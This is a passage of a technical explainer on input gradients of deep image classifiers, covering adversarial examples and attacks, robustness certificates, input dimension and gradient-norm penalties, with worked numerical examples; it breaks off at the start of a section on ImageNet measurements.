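# Input gradients and the robustness, generalisation and feature use of deep classifiers

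## Classifiers, input gradients and what is claimed about them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "lorry". Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of its outputs with respect to every pixel value. Each derivative measures how fast that output rises or falls as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Most classifiers of interest are deep neural networks with millions of weights. Few things about them are easy to write down, but anyone who has the weights can compute the input gradient for any image in roughly twice the time it takes to classify the image.

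Interest in input gradients has two sources. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on new data. They reasoned that a small change to an input should not change the output, so they added a term to the training objective that depends on the network's sensitivity to its input. They reported significant improvements on several test sets. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to explain how networks classify images. They computed the derivative of one class's score with respect to each pixel of a photograph and displayed the magnitudes as a "saliency map", in which the bright pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. The maps located objects reasonably well. A method built on them reached 46.4% error in the localisation task of the 2013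 ImageNet challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was trained without object positions.

Later researchers made many more claims about the same vector, for instance that small input gradients protect a network from manipulation, or that a gradient resembling the object shows that the network relies on the object. Checking these claims requires careful definitions, starting with which output to differentiate.

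### From pixels to a loss, and back

A network receives an image as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel (three per pixel for colour images). Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the nonlinear function and yields one number per class, the *logit*, written z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The network predicts the class with the largest logit. The *margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so it is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

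Training reduces a single number, the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class y. The loss is near zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls to zero.

Backpropagation computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. It starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for every other class. Multiplying by the transpose of the last weight matrix gives the derivatives with respect to that layer's inputs. Backpropagation then sets to zero the entries of ReLU units that were off, and repeats these two steps one layer further down. At each layer, combining the incoming derivatives with the layer's inputs gives the derivative for every weight. Ordinary training stops at the weights of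 the first layer, and Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counts 2L − 1 multiplications by weight matrices for such a training step in an L-layer network. One more multiplication, by the transpose of the first weight matrix, gives the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

The same backward pass can start from any scalar. Starting from the training loss gives the *loss gradient*, starting from one class's logit gives that class's *logit gradient*, and starting from the margin gives the *margin gradient*. The *input-output Jacobian* is the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of all the outputs, here the logits, and computing it takes one backward pass per class.

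A model with two pixels and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Let z_A = 4x₁ + x₂ and z_B = x₁ + 5x₂, and take the image (0.8, 0.4), whose correct class is A. The logits are 3.6 and 2.8, the margin is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and the loss is 0.37.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gradient of A | coefficients of z_A | (4, 1) |
| Logit gradient of B | coefficients of z_B | (1, 5) |
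| Jacobian | the two logit gradients as rows | (4, 1) over (1, 5) |
| Margin gradient | (4, 1) − (1, 5) | (3, −4) |
| Loss gradient | −0.31 × (4, 1) + 0.31 × (1, 5) | (−0.93, 1.24) |

The last row follows from a general formula that Croce and Hein (2020) give in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The loss gradient is (p_y − 1) times the correct class's logit gradient, plus every other logit gradient weighted by its class's probability. With two classes, it always points opposite to the margin gradient. With more classes, this can fail because the margin gradient includes only the highest-scoring wrong class, while the loss gradient includes all of them.

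The choice of scalar matters a good deal. Multiplying every weight in the model by ten doesn't change the label the classifier gives any image, but it makes the logit and margin gradients ten times longer. The loss gradient shrinks from a length of 1.55 to about 0.017, because the probability of class B drops from 0.31 to 0.0003.

### Networks made of flat pieces

A ReLU network is closer to this toy model than it looks. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, spell out why. At a given image each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its input through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. As long as that on-off pattern holds, each ReLU layer amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, so the whole chain of layers collapses into a single matrix plus a constant vector:

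V = W_(L+1) Σ_L W_L … Σ_1 W_1

Here the W are the weight matrices and the Σ are the on-off matrices. The set of images that share a pattern is a convex polytope, the intersection of one half-space per hidden unit. Within this polytope the network is affine (linear plus a constant), and its Jacobian is the matrix V. A network may have very few of these regions. For example, *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) works through a small network for the "exclusive or" function of two inputs that divides the plane into three regions.

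Every logit gradient is therefore constant inside a region. At a border, some unit switches on or off and the gradient can jump, although the logits stay continuous. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) equates the points where the gradient is discontinuous with the region borders. The loss gradient, however, can vary within a region. Etmann points out that a quantity computed from it stays constant there only if the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits does too, and softmax probabilities normally change as the image moves. The two-pixel model has only one region, yet its loss gradient gets shorter as an image moves deeper into class A.

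Exact linearity does not reach far in normally trained networks. Croce and colleagues plotted the linear regions of two small one-hidden-layer networks, one of them trained on MNIST (a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits), and found the regions too small to support any useful guarantee about nearby inputs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), notes that a smooth function approximates the network well on a scale coarser than the regions, which is why it makes sense to speak of the network's curvature even though each region is flat.

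### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that the classifier gets it wrong. In the two-pixel model, subtracting 0.12 from the first pixel and adding 0.12 to the second changes the logits to 3.24 and 3.28, which flips the label from A to B. Adding 0.12 to both pixels leaves the label at A. Deep networks show the same contrast. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that only very strong random noise fools most of them, while a well-chosen change too faint to notice succeeds on virtually any image.

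Whether a change to an input is small depends on how its size is measured. The L2 size of a change is its Euclidean length, and its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) uses a common limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The limit is an L-infinity size of 8/255, which allows each colour value to move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If all 3,072 values move that far, the L2 size is about 1.74, so limits in the two norms are not interchangeable. Both measures may mean little outside vision, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues say that the relevance of these geometric findings to language or tabular data depends on whether such measures are meaningful there.

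The loss gradient is the obvious tool for finding adversarial examples. The one-step "fast gradient sign" attack changes each pixel by the full limit ε, up or down according to the sign of its derivative. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many smaller steps, recomputing the loss gradient after each and bringing the image back within the limit if necessary. PGD increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative loss, hence the name. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on first derivatives would do much better.

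*Adversarial training* puts this attack inside the training loop. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise the expected value of the worst loss within the limit:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

At each step, adversarial training attacks a batch of training images with PGD, using the current weights, and then updates the weights on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks. This was a large advance in 2017, but later methods have surpassed it.

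Figures of this kind are *robust accuracies*, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the limit. A better attack can only lower them. The rescaled two-pixel model shows how an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist, since a network with very large logits has a loss gradient close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. At its original scale, nearly all entries of the loss gradient had vanished and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no decision, made the measurement far more accurate. *Gradient masking* is the general name for gradients that are small or uninformative at the data although adversarial examples lie close by.

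Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks without any settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, also has full access to the network. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradient because it only queries the outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein applied the set to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models, so robustness figures older than AutoAttack deserve some suspicion. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for over 120 defences.

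### New data and the data manifold

The *generalisation gap* measures Drucker and Le Cun's original concern, performance on new data. It is the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on fresh data from the same source. Generalisation is separate from robustness, since standard models generalise well on clean images but have very low robust accuracy.

Many arguments connect the two topics through an assumption about where natural images lie. Almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static, so natural images occupy a tiny part of the space. The usual idealisation is that they lie near a *data manifold*, a curved surface whose dimension k is far smaller than the number of pixel values d. At a point on the surface, the directions in which one can move slightly and stay close to it form a k-dimensional flat space, the *tangent space*. Any vector at that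 point, including an input gradient, splits in exactly one way into an *on-manifold component* inside the tangent space and an *off-manifold component* perpendicular to it. For example, thickening the stroke of a handwritten 3 moves the image along the manifold, while scattering faint grey specks around the stroke moves it off the manifold.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measure how well a vector aligns with the data manifold by dividing the length of its on-manifold component by the length of the whole vector. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the dimension of the input space. One of their datasets consists of generated digits on a known 10-dimensional manifold in 1,024 dimensions. A random vector there scores about 0.1, so a score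 of 0.3 would be evidence of real alignment.

Nobody knows the manifold for photographs, and even its dimension is hard to estimate. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on 6,742 images of the digit 1. The estimates ranged from 7.9 to 84.7, and half fell within the accepted range of 8 to 11. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 for ImageNet. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that images of different classes lie on disconnected manifolds of different dimensions. If so, a decision boundary could lie entirely outside these manifolds.

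Unconstrained adversarial attacks mostly leave the data manifold, but adversarial examples can also lie on it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used synthetic letters from a generator they had built, so that they could compute the nearest point on the manifold. For almost every adversarial example, that point was the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. This is less striking than it sounds, because a random change would do much the same in so many dimensions. They also constructed adversarial examples that stay on the manifold, which took more effort, and argued that these are generalisation errors. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), which used real images and approximate manifolds, on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than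 off-manifold ones against both standard and adversarially trained networks.

### Four properties and three strengths of claim

The claims concern four properties of input gradients. *Length* is usually the L2 norm. *Direction* is the gradient divided by its length, which researchers compare with the image itself, the tangent space or what people recognise as the object. *Input curvature* is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The fourth property is an *average over a dataset*. Opposite gradients would cancel in a plain average, so the usual quantity is the *average gradient outer product*, the mean of the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian. In the two-pixel model, where the Jacobian is the same everywhere, this is the matrix with rows (17, 9) and (9, 26). The diagonal entries measure the logits' overall sensitivity to each pixel, and the off-diagonal entry, 9, measures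 how far the two sensitivities align.

Claims about these properties can have one of three strengths. The weakest claim is that the property *accompanies* a behaviour. For example, Chan and colleagues show that on CIFAR-10 images, a standard model's loss gradients look like noise, while an adversarially trained model's loosely resemble the image. The resemblance and the robustness could both be by-products of something else in the training.

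A stronger claim is that *imposing* the property on a network produces the behaviour, and testing it requires an intervention. Chan and colleagues trained a student network to match the loss gradients of a robust teacher. They penalised the squared difference between the two sets of gradients, and also trained the student to fool a second network that learned to tell them apart. The student trained only on natural images, yet in some cases it came close to the robustness of a network adversarially trained from scratch. This is causal evidence, but the measurements predate AutoAttack. The experiment also cannot isolate visual resemblance as the cause, because a teacher's gradients carry much of what the teacher has learned.

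The strongest claim is that the property *suffices to determine* the behaviour, so that any two networks that agree on the property must also agree on the behaviour. One counterexample is enough to refute this. Multiplying the two-pixel model's weights by ten left every adversarial example where it was but made the loss gradient about 90 times shorter, so the length of the loss gradient at the data cannot by itself determine how robust a network is. Logit gradients have a different problem, because adding the same function of the image to every logit changes all the logit gradients but none of the probabilities. Neither counterexample refutes the two weaker claims. A penalty on loss-gradient length may still make networks more robust in practice, provided that training does not shorten the gradient merely by inflating the logits, and only experiments can settle whether the penalty improves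 robustness.

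## Gradient length and the distance to the decision boundary

The *decision boundary* around a correctly classified image is the set of points where the margin falls to zero. An attack succeeds when it pushes the image across this boundary, so the network's robustness at that image is the distance to the boundary, measured in the norm that limits the attack. This distance is hard to compute. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that checking exactly whether any change within a given limit can alter a ReLU network's label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The margin gradient can be used to estimate the distance with little computation.

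### The distance formula and its premises

If the margin is linear around an image x, with gradient g, adding a change δ to the image changes the margin by g·δ, the sum over all input values of derivative times change. The attacker wants this sum to be as negative as possible. Under an L-infinity limit ε, the best change moves every value by ε against the sign of its derivative, which lowers the margin by ε times the L1 norm of g (the sum of the absolute derivatives). Under an L2 limit ε, the best change points in the opposite direction to g and lowers the margin by ε times the L2 norm of g.

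The norm that appears on the gradient is the *dual norm* of the one that limits the attack. For an attack limited in the Lp norm it is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The attack reaches the boundary when the fall equals the margin, so

distance ≈ m / ‖g‖_q

In the two-pixel model, the margin is 0.8 and the margin gradient is (3, −4). The L-infinity distance is 0.8/7 = 0.114, so moving each pixel by 0.12 was enough to flip the label. The L2 distance is 0.8/5 = 0.16.

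The estimate has three premises:

1. The margin is linear all the way to the boundary. This often fails in deep networks: *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an image and its fast-gradient adversarial example lie in different linear regions.
2. The nearest boundary is the one with the runner-up class. Suppose class B is 1 logit behind and the gradient of the difference has norm 1, while class C is 2 logits behind but the corresponding norm is 4. Then C is the closer threat, at a distance of 0.5 against 1. The remedy is to compute the ratio for every wrong class and take the smallest.
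3. Every input can move as far as the attack needs. Pixel values stop at 0 and 1, so a black pixel can't get darker, and the true distance may be larger than the estimate.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that, for linear classifiers with unrestricted inputs, the smallest of these ratios is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit L-infinity attack on a two-class linear classifier that moves the input by twice this distance, to a point where the score has the same magnitude but the opposite sign.

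The distance to the decision boundary depends heavily on the norm used to measure it. For a linear margin over 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight equal to plus or minus 0.01 and a margin of 1, the L1 norm of the gradient is 30.72, so the L-infinity distance is 1/30.72, or about 0.033. This is 8.3/255, so an attack within the usual limit of 8/255 just fails to change the classification. The L2 norm is 0.01 × √3072 = 0.554, which gives an L2 distance of about 1.8. Changing every value by 0.033 with random signs would typically change the margin by only 0.018, because the contributions mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the signs so that every change reduces the margin.

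If a single input instead carries all of that L2 length, its weight is 0.554 and the L1 norm falls from 30.72 to 0.554. Flipping the label would then require changing that input by 1.8, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. L2 length therefore cannot determine L-infinity robustness, even for a linear classifier with a known margin. In trained networks, however, the L1 and L2 norms seem to vary mostly together. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the average L1 and L2 norms of the loss gradient were almost perfectly proportional, although the ratio depended on the number of inputs.

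### Why a short gradient proves little

Suppose we multiply all the logits in the 3,072-input example by 10. With two classes, the loss gradient is −(1 − p) times the margin gradient, where p is the probability of the correct class.

| Quantity | Original | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 10 |
| L1 norm of the margin gradient | 30.72 | 307.2 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
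| Loss gradient length, as a multiple of the original margin gradient's | 0.269 | 0.00045 |
| L-infinity distance to the boundary | 0.033 | 0.033 |

As in the two-pixel model, the boundary has not moved, so the distance to it is unchanged. The longer margin gradient would suggest a more fragile classifier, and the shorter loss gradient a more robust one. Only the ratio of the margin to the length of the margin gradient stays the same, because the factor of 10 cancels.

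The loss gradient can be put right in the two-class case by correcting for confidence:

distance ≈ (1 − p) · log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖loss gradient‖_q

A short loss gradient may thus mean that the margin really changes slowly, or only that p is close to 1.

In practice, though, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the loss gradient predicted vulnerability fairly well. They applied the same first-order argument to the loss, which an attack of size ε raises by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of a single architecture with several defences at many strengths, then attacked them with PGD. The average loss-gradient norm nearly determined the share of images whose predicted label changed, whichever defence they had used. This is probably because networks that share an architecture and a dataset end up with logits on similar scales, so the loss gradient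 tracks the ratio. That may not hold across networks of different kinds. The attacks were also limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255, and a linear approximation is most likely to be accurate for such small changes.

Even without any rescaling, the loss on test images can rise while accuracy improves, as happened in the training curves of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues from about the 40th pass through the data.

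### From an estimate to a guarantee

The formula uses the gradient at one point, but the margin may well fall faster a little further away. A *Lipschitz constant* accounts for this by bounding the length of the gradient throughout a region. A function has Lipschitz constant L on a region if, between any two points there, its output changes by at most L times the distance between them.

Hein and Andriushchenko turned this into a guarantee for individual images. Let c be the predicted class and j any other. Along the straight line from x to a changed image, the difference z_c − z_j changes by the accumulated slope along the way. Within a distance R of x, the slope is at most K_j(R), the largest dual norm that the gradient of z_c − z_j takes anywhere in that ball. An attack that stays inside the ball must therefore have at least the size (z_c − z_j) / K_j(R) to make class j win. No attack smaller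 than the following radius can change the label:

max over R of min{ R, min over j ≠ c of (z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / K_j(R) }

R appears inside the minimum because the bound on the slope holds only within the ball. Suppose the margin is 1 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 30.72 at the image but reaches a maximum of 40 within 0.025 of it. The guaranteed radius is then 0.025, whereas dividing the margin by the gradient norm at the image gives an estimate of 0.033. The theorem requires continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends it to these networks. A guarantee of this kind, called a *certificate*, covers only the stability of the label, which may still be incorrect.

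K_j(R) is difficult to find. Hein and Andriushchenko derived bounds for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with depth. A single constant for the whole input space is easier to bound but can be very pessimistic. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, and a global constant reflects only the sharp changes. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones.

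Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, accepted the global constant and tried to make it useful. Their certificate for L2 attacks is

m / (√2 · L)

where L bounds how much the whole vector of logits can change. The factor √2 covers the worst case, in which the correct logit falls and a wrong one rises by the same amount. To get L, they multiplied bounds for the separate layers. A weight matrix contributes its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU layer contributes 1.

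A product of this kind assumes that one input change can be the worst for every layer at once, which is rarely true. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the resulting bound was on a small network with ordinary training. It was about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope near each image instead would have increased the certified radius by only another factor of 1.13, and the attacks they found would still have been 1.82 times larger than that radius. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack had a size of 0.97.

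They then trained the network for the certificate by adding √2·c·L to every wrong logit, where c is the radius they wanted. Inflating the logits gives no advantage, since L grows with them. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, so half the images now had a proven radius larger than the typical attack on the ordinary network. The product bound also became much tighter, at only 1.42 times the steepest slope found.

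More recent work designs the architecture to limit the network's Lipschitz constant. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the network, and one forward pass gives both the label and the certificate. Brau and colleagues note that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin at an image, yet a far smaller change to the image may reduce that margin to zero. They also describe an ideal case for two classes, in which the score is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 around the boundary. Near the boundary, the score then equals the distance to it, so the certificate no longer underestimates that distance.

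*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 92.7% clean accuracy that certifies 81.7% of test images at an L2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, its best figures at 36/255 are 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. These radii are small. A change of L2 size 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than one of its 255 steps. The method also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because the input sets some of the weights in their attention layers, so no finite constant bounds the slope over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

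### Do more pixels make a classifier more fragile?

In the worked example, thousands of tiny weights add up to a large L1 norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) based an influential explanation of adversarial examples on this. If n weights have average size a, an L-infinity attack of size ε changes the output by ε·a·n. This change grows with n even when ε is fixed, so with enough inputs even a linear model has adversarial examples. In the paper's demonstration, moving every pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

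The distance formula shows a gap in the argument. The classifier's output is a sum over n inputs, and if it also grows with n, the ratio stays the same. Tanay and Griffin (2016) had already identified this gap in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged the same 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, about the same change per pixel.

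Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend a weaker version of the argument, based on how networks are initialised. Before training, the weights are random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, which keeps signals from growing or vanishing as they pass through the layers. For a unit with d inputs, a typical weight then has size 1/√d. The weights are unrelated to the image, so the terms in the unit's output mostly cancel, and the size of the output does not depend on d. An L-infinity attack changes each input in the direction of its weight's sign, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Their sum grows like d × 1/√d = √d, and the distance to the boundary shrinks like 1/√d.

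In the worked example, doubling the image's width and height gives 12,288 inputs and shrinks the weights to 0.005. The L1 norm doubles to 61.4, so if the margin stays at 1, the L-infinity distance halves to 0.016. The L2 norm stays at 0.554 and the L2 distance at 1.8, but that distance now corresponds to half the change per pixel.

Their theorem extends this from one unit to almost any feedforward ReLU network, with surprisingly little dependence on the architecture. It assumes that

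- each ReLU layer switches off half its inputs, independently of the weights;
- the weights have mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit;
- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a unit are uncorrelated;
- for the L1 result, every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output.

These assumptions hold well at initialisation but fail after training. The theorem also does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that most modern image networks have.

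*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) reaches a matching conclusion for random networks without using gradients. The simplest case is a fully connected network with odd activation functions, so that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. Rotating the input of such a network is statistically equivalent to drawing new random weights. On the sphere of all rotated inputs, the output is positive on one half and negative on the other. When the dimension d is high, nearly every point of a sphere lies close to any set that covers half of it. A point with the opposite sign therefore almost certainly lies within a distance of about 1/√d times the length of the input. Unlike the first-order argument, this argument does not assume linearity.

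For convolutional networks, though, d in Daniely's theorem is the number of channels at each position, not the number of pixels. An ordinary colour image has three channels, which makes the guaranteed distance longer than the image vector, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a standard network that reads raw pixels. Like the theorem of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, it also describes untrained networks.

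To test whether the gradient still grows with input size after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a network at each size. The average L1 norm of the trained networks' loss gradients grew in proportion to √d. Adversarial vulnerability rose with the norm, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Adversarial training weakened the trend. Strong enough adversarial training removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same strength.

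Copied pixels add no information, so a network could average each block of copies and then classify the small image, leaving its L-infinity distance to the decision boundary unchanged. Extra inputs therefore need not make a classifier fragile. Ordinary training does not produce this averaging solution, whereas the regularised linear classifiers of Tanay and Griffin apparently came close to it.

Real photographs contain more information at higher resolution, but networks trained on them can still be fooled by smaller changes per pixel. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank photographs of seeds and food and a set of AI-generated images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, with four architectures and with or without defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel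 needed to fool each network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This change fell as resolution rose on all three datasets. For the most robust network at each size, it fell by a factor of between about 6 and just over 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

For a fixed margin, the square-root law implies a constant L2 distance and therefore a 39-fold fall, since the number of inputs grew 39 times. The most robust networks did better than the law predicts, and their total L2 distance increased by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. In undefended networks, the fall ranged from 7-fold to 28-fold on the food photographs and from 8-fold to 132-fold on the AI-generated images, where the task was to name the generator. Trained networks therefore followed the direction the argument predicts, but not the exponent. Because the experiment measured attacks rather than gradients, it cannot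 show whether longer gradients or smaller margins were responsible.

One of the four architectures resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels before processing it, so its number of inputs stayed constant. The change needed to fool its undefended version still fell 6.5-fold on the food photographs, so the number of network inputs cannot explain that drop. Sharper images may contain fine detail that an attacker can use and that blurred images lack, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not establish how much of the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks.

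## Training with a penalty on gradient length

In the networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, short loss gradients went with robustness, which suggests training a network to have them. The objective adds a *gradient norm penalty* to the ordinary loss:

min over θ of E[ loss(x, y; θ) + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y; θ)‖ ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Versions use different norms, and some square the norm. Unlike adversarial training, the basic method needs only natural images.

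### The link to adversarial training

Let g be the loss gradient at an image x, and let ε be the L-infinity limit on the attack. If the loss is linear within the limit, the fast gradient sign attack is the strongest possible, and it gives

max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖₁

To first order, training with an L1 penalty and λ = ε is the same as training on single-step attacks. In the two-pixel model, the loss is 0.37 and the L1 norm of its gradient is 2.17, so for ε = 0.12 the formula gives a loss of 0.63 after the attack. The true value is higher, at 0.71, because the cross-entropy loss curves upwards even where the logits are linear.

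Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive the squared penalty in a similar way. They replace the hard limit on the attacker's change δ with a term ‖δ‖²/(2c) subtracted from the increase in loss, so larger changes are allowed but penalised more. To first order, the attacker's best net gain is c/2 times the squared dual norm of g. They also prove that three conditions together guarantee robustness at an image: the loss is well below the level at which the label changes, its gradient is short, and the linear approximation has only a small error nearby. Ordinary training lowers the loss and the penalty shortens the gradient, but nothing in the objective directly keeps the approximation error small.

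### Double backpropagation

To reduce the penalty, training has to know how the input gradient would change if each weight changed. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation finds this out in four steps:

1. A forward pass computes the logits and the loss, and stores the values at every layer.
2. A backward pass yields the loss gradient. At each activation function (the nonlinear function in a layer), it multiplies by that function's slope at the stored value.
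3. The training code computes the norm of this gradient, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the loss.
4. A second backpropagation computes the derivative of the sum with respect to every weight. It goes back through the operations of step 2 and then through those of step 1, because the slopes and probabilities in step 2 came from the forward pass.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch when training with the penalty. Ordinary training takes two. Adversarial training with three PGD steps takes eight, two for each attack step and two for the weight update. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 0.75 with ordinary training and 2.94 with adversarial training, so training with the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training.

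Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. They took a small step of length h from the image along the normalised gradient and used the squared change in loss divided by h²:

‖g‖₂² ≈ ( (loss(x + h·g/‖g‖₂) − loss(x)) / h )²

This needs only the loss at two points, so ordinary first derivatives are enough. Finlay and Oberman trained ImageNet networks this way in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, about 50% longer than standard training.

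### Small images and early doubts

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested the penalty as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks with a squared L2 penalty on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For comparison, they trained undefended networks, networks adversarially trained on single-step attacks, and "distilled" networks, which are trained on the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the network. They then ran *transfer attacks*, which compute adversarial examples on one network and test them on another. The penalised networks resisted these attacks best when the changes were large. The adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better for changes up to 0.3 per pixel, the size used in their training.

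Transfer attacks are a weak test because the attacker does not use the target's gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez noted that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to attacks computed directly on them. They also chose λ by accuracy under transferred attacks, which favours the penalty on this test. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against direct attacks.

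They also asked 11 people to label adversarial images without seeing the originals. The attacks had altered each digit until a network assigned it a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, people picked that wrong class as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against the penalised network and 2.0% of those made against the undefended one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. So fooling the penalised network more often required changing what the image looked like to a person, as one would hope of a robust network. But the study was small and did not include an adversarially trained network. The difference in how often people found the networks' mistakes unreasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08.

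According to Finlay and Oberman, researchers had by 2019 become sceptical of any defence based on small gradients, because several had relied on gradient masking. The evidence for gradient penalties was mixed, and they had not matched multi-step adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman reported that their own penalty was competitive with it, and they tested the penalty with gradient-free attacks to rule out masking, but their measurements predate AutoAttack. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues wrote that no gradient penalty had yet performed competitively on ImageNet.

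### The penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues first measured the gradient length of existing ImageNet networks by averaging the L1 norm of the loss gradient over 10,000 validation images. Swin-B and Swin-L are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate the patches through attention layers. ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network.

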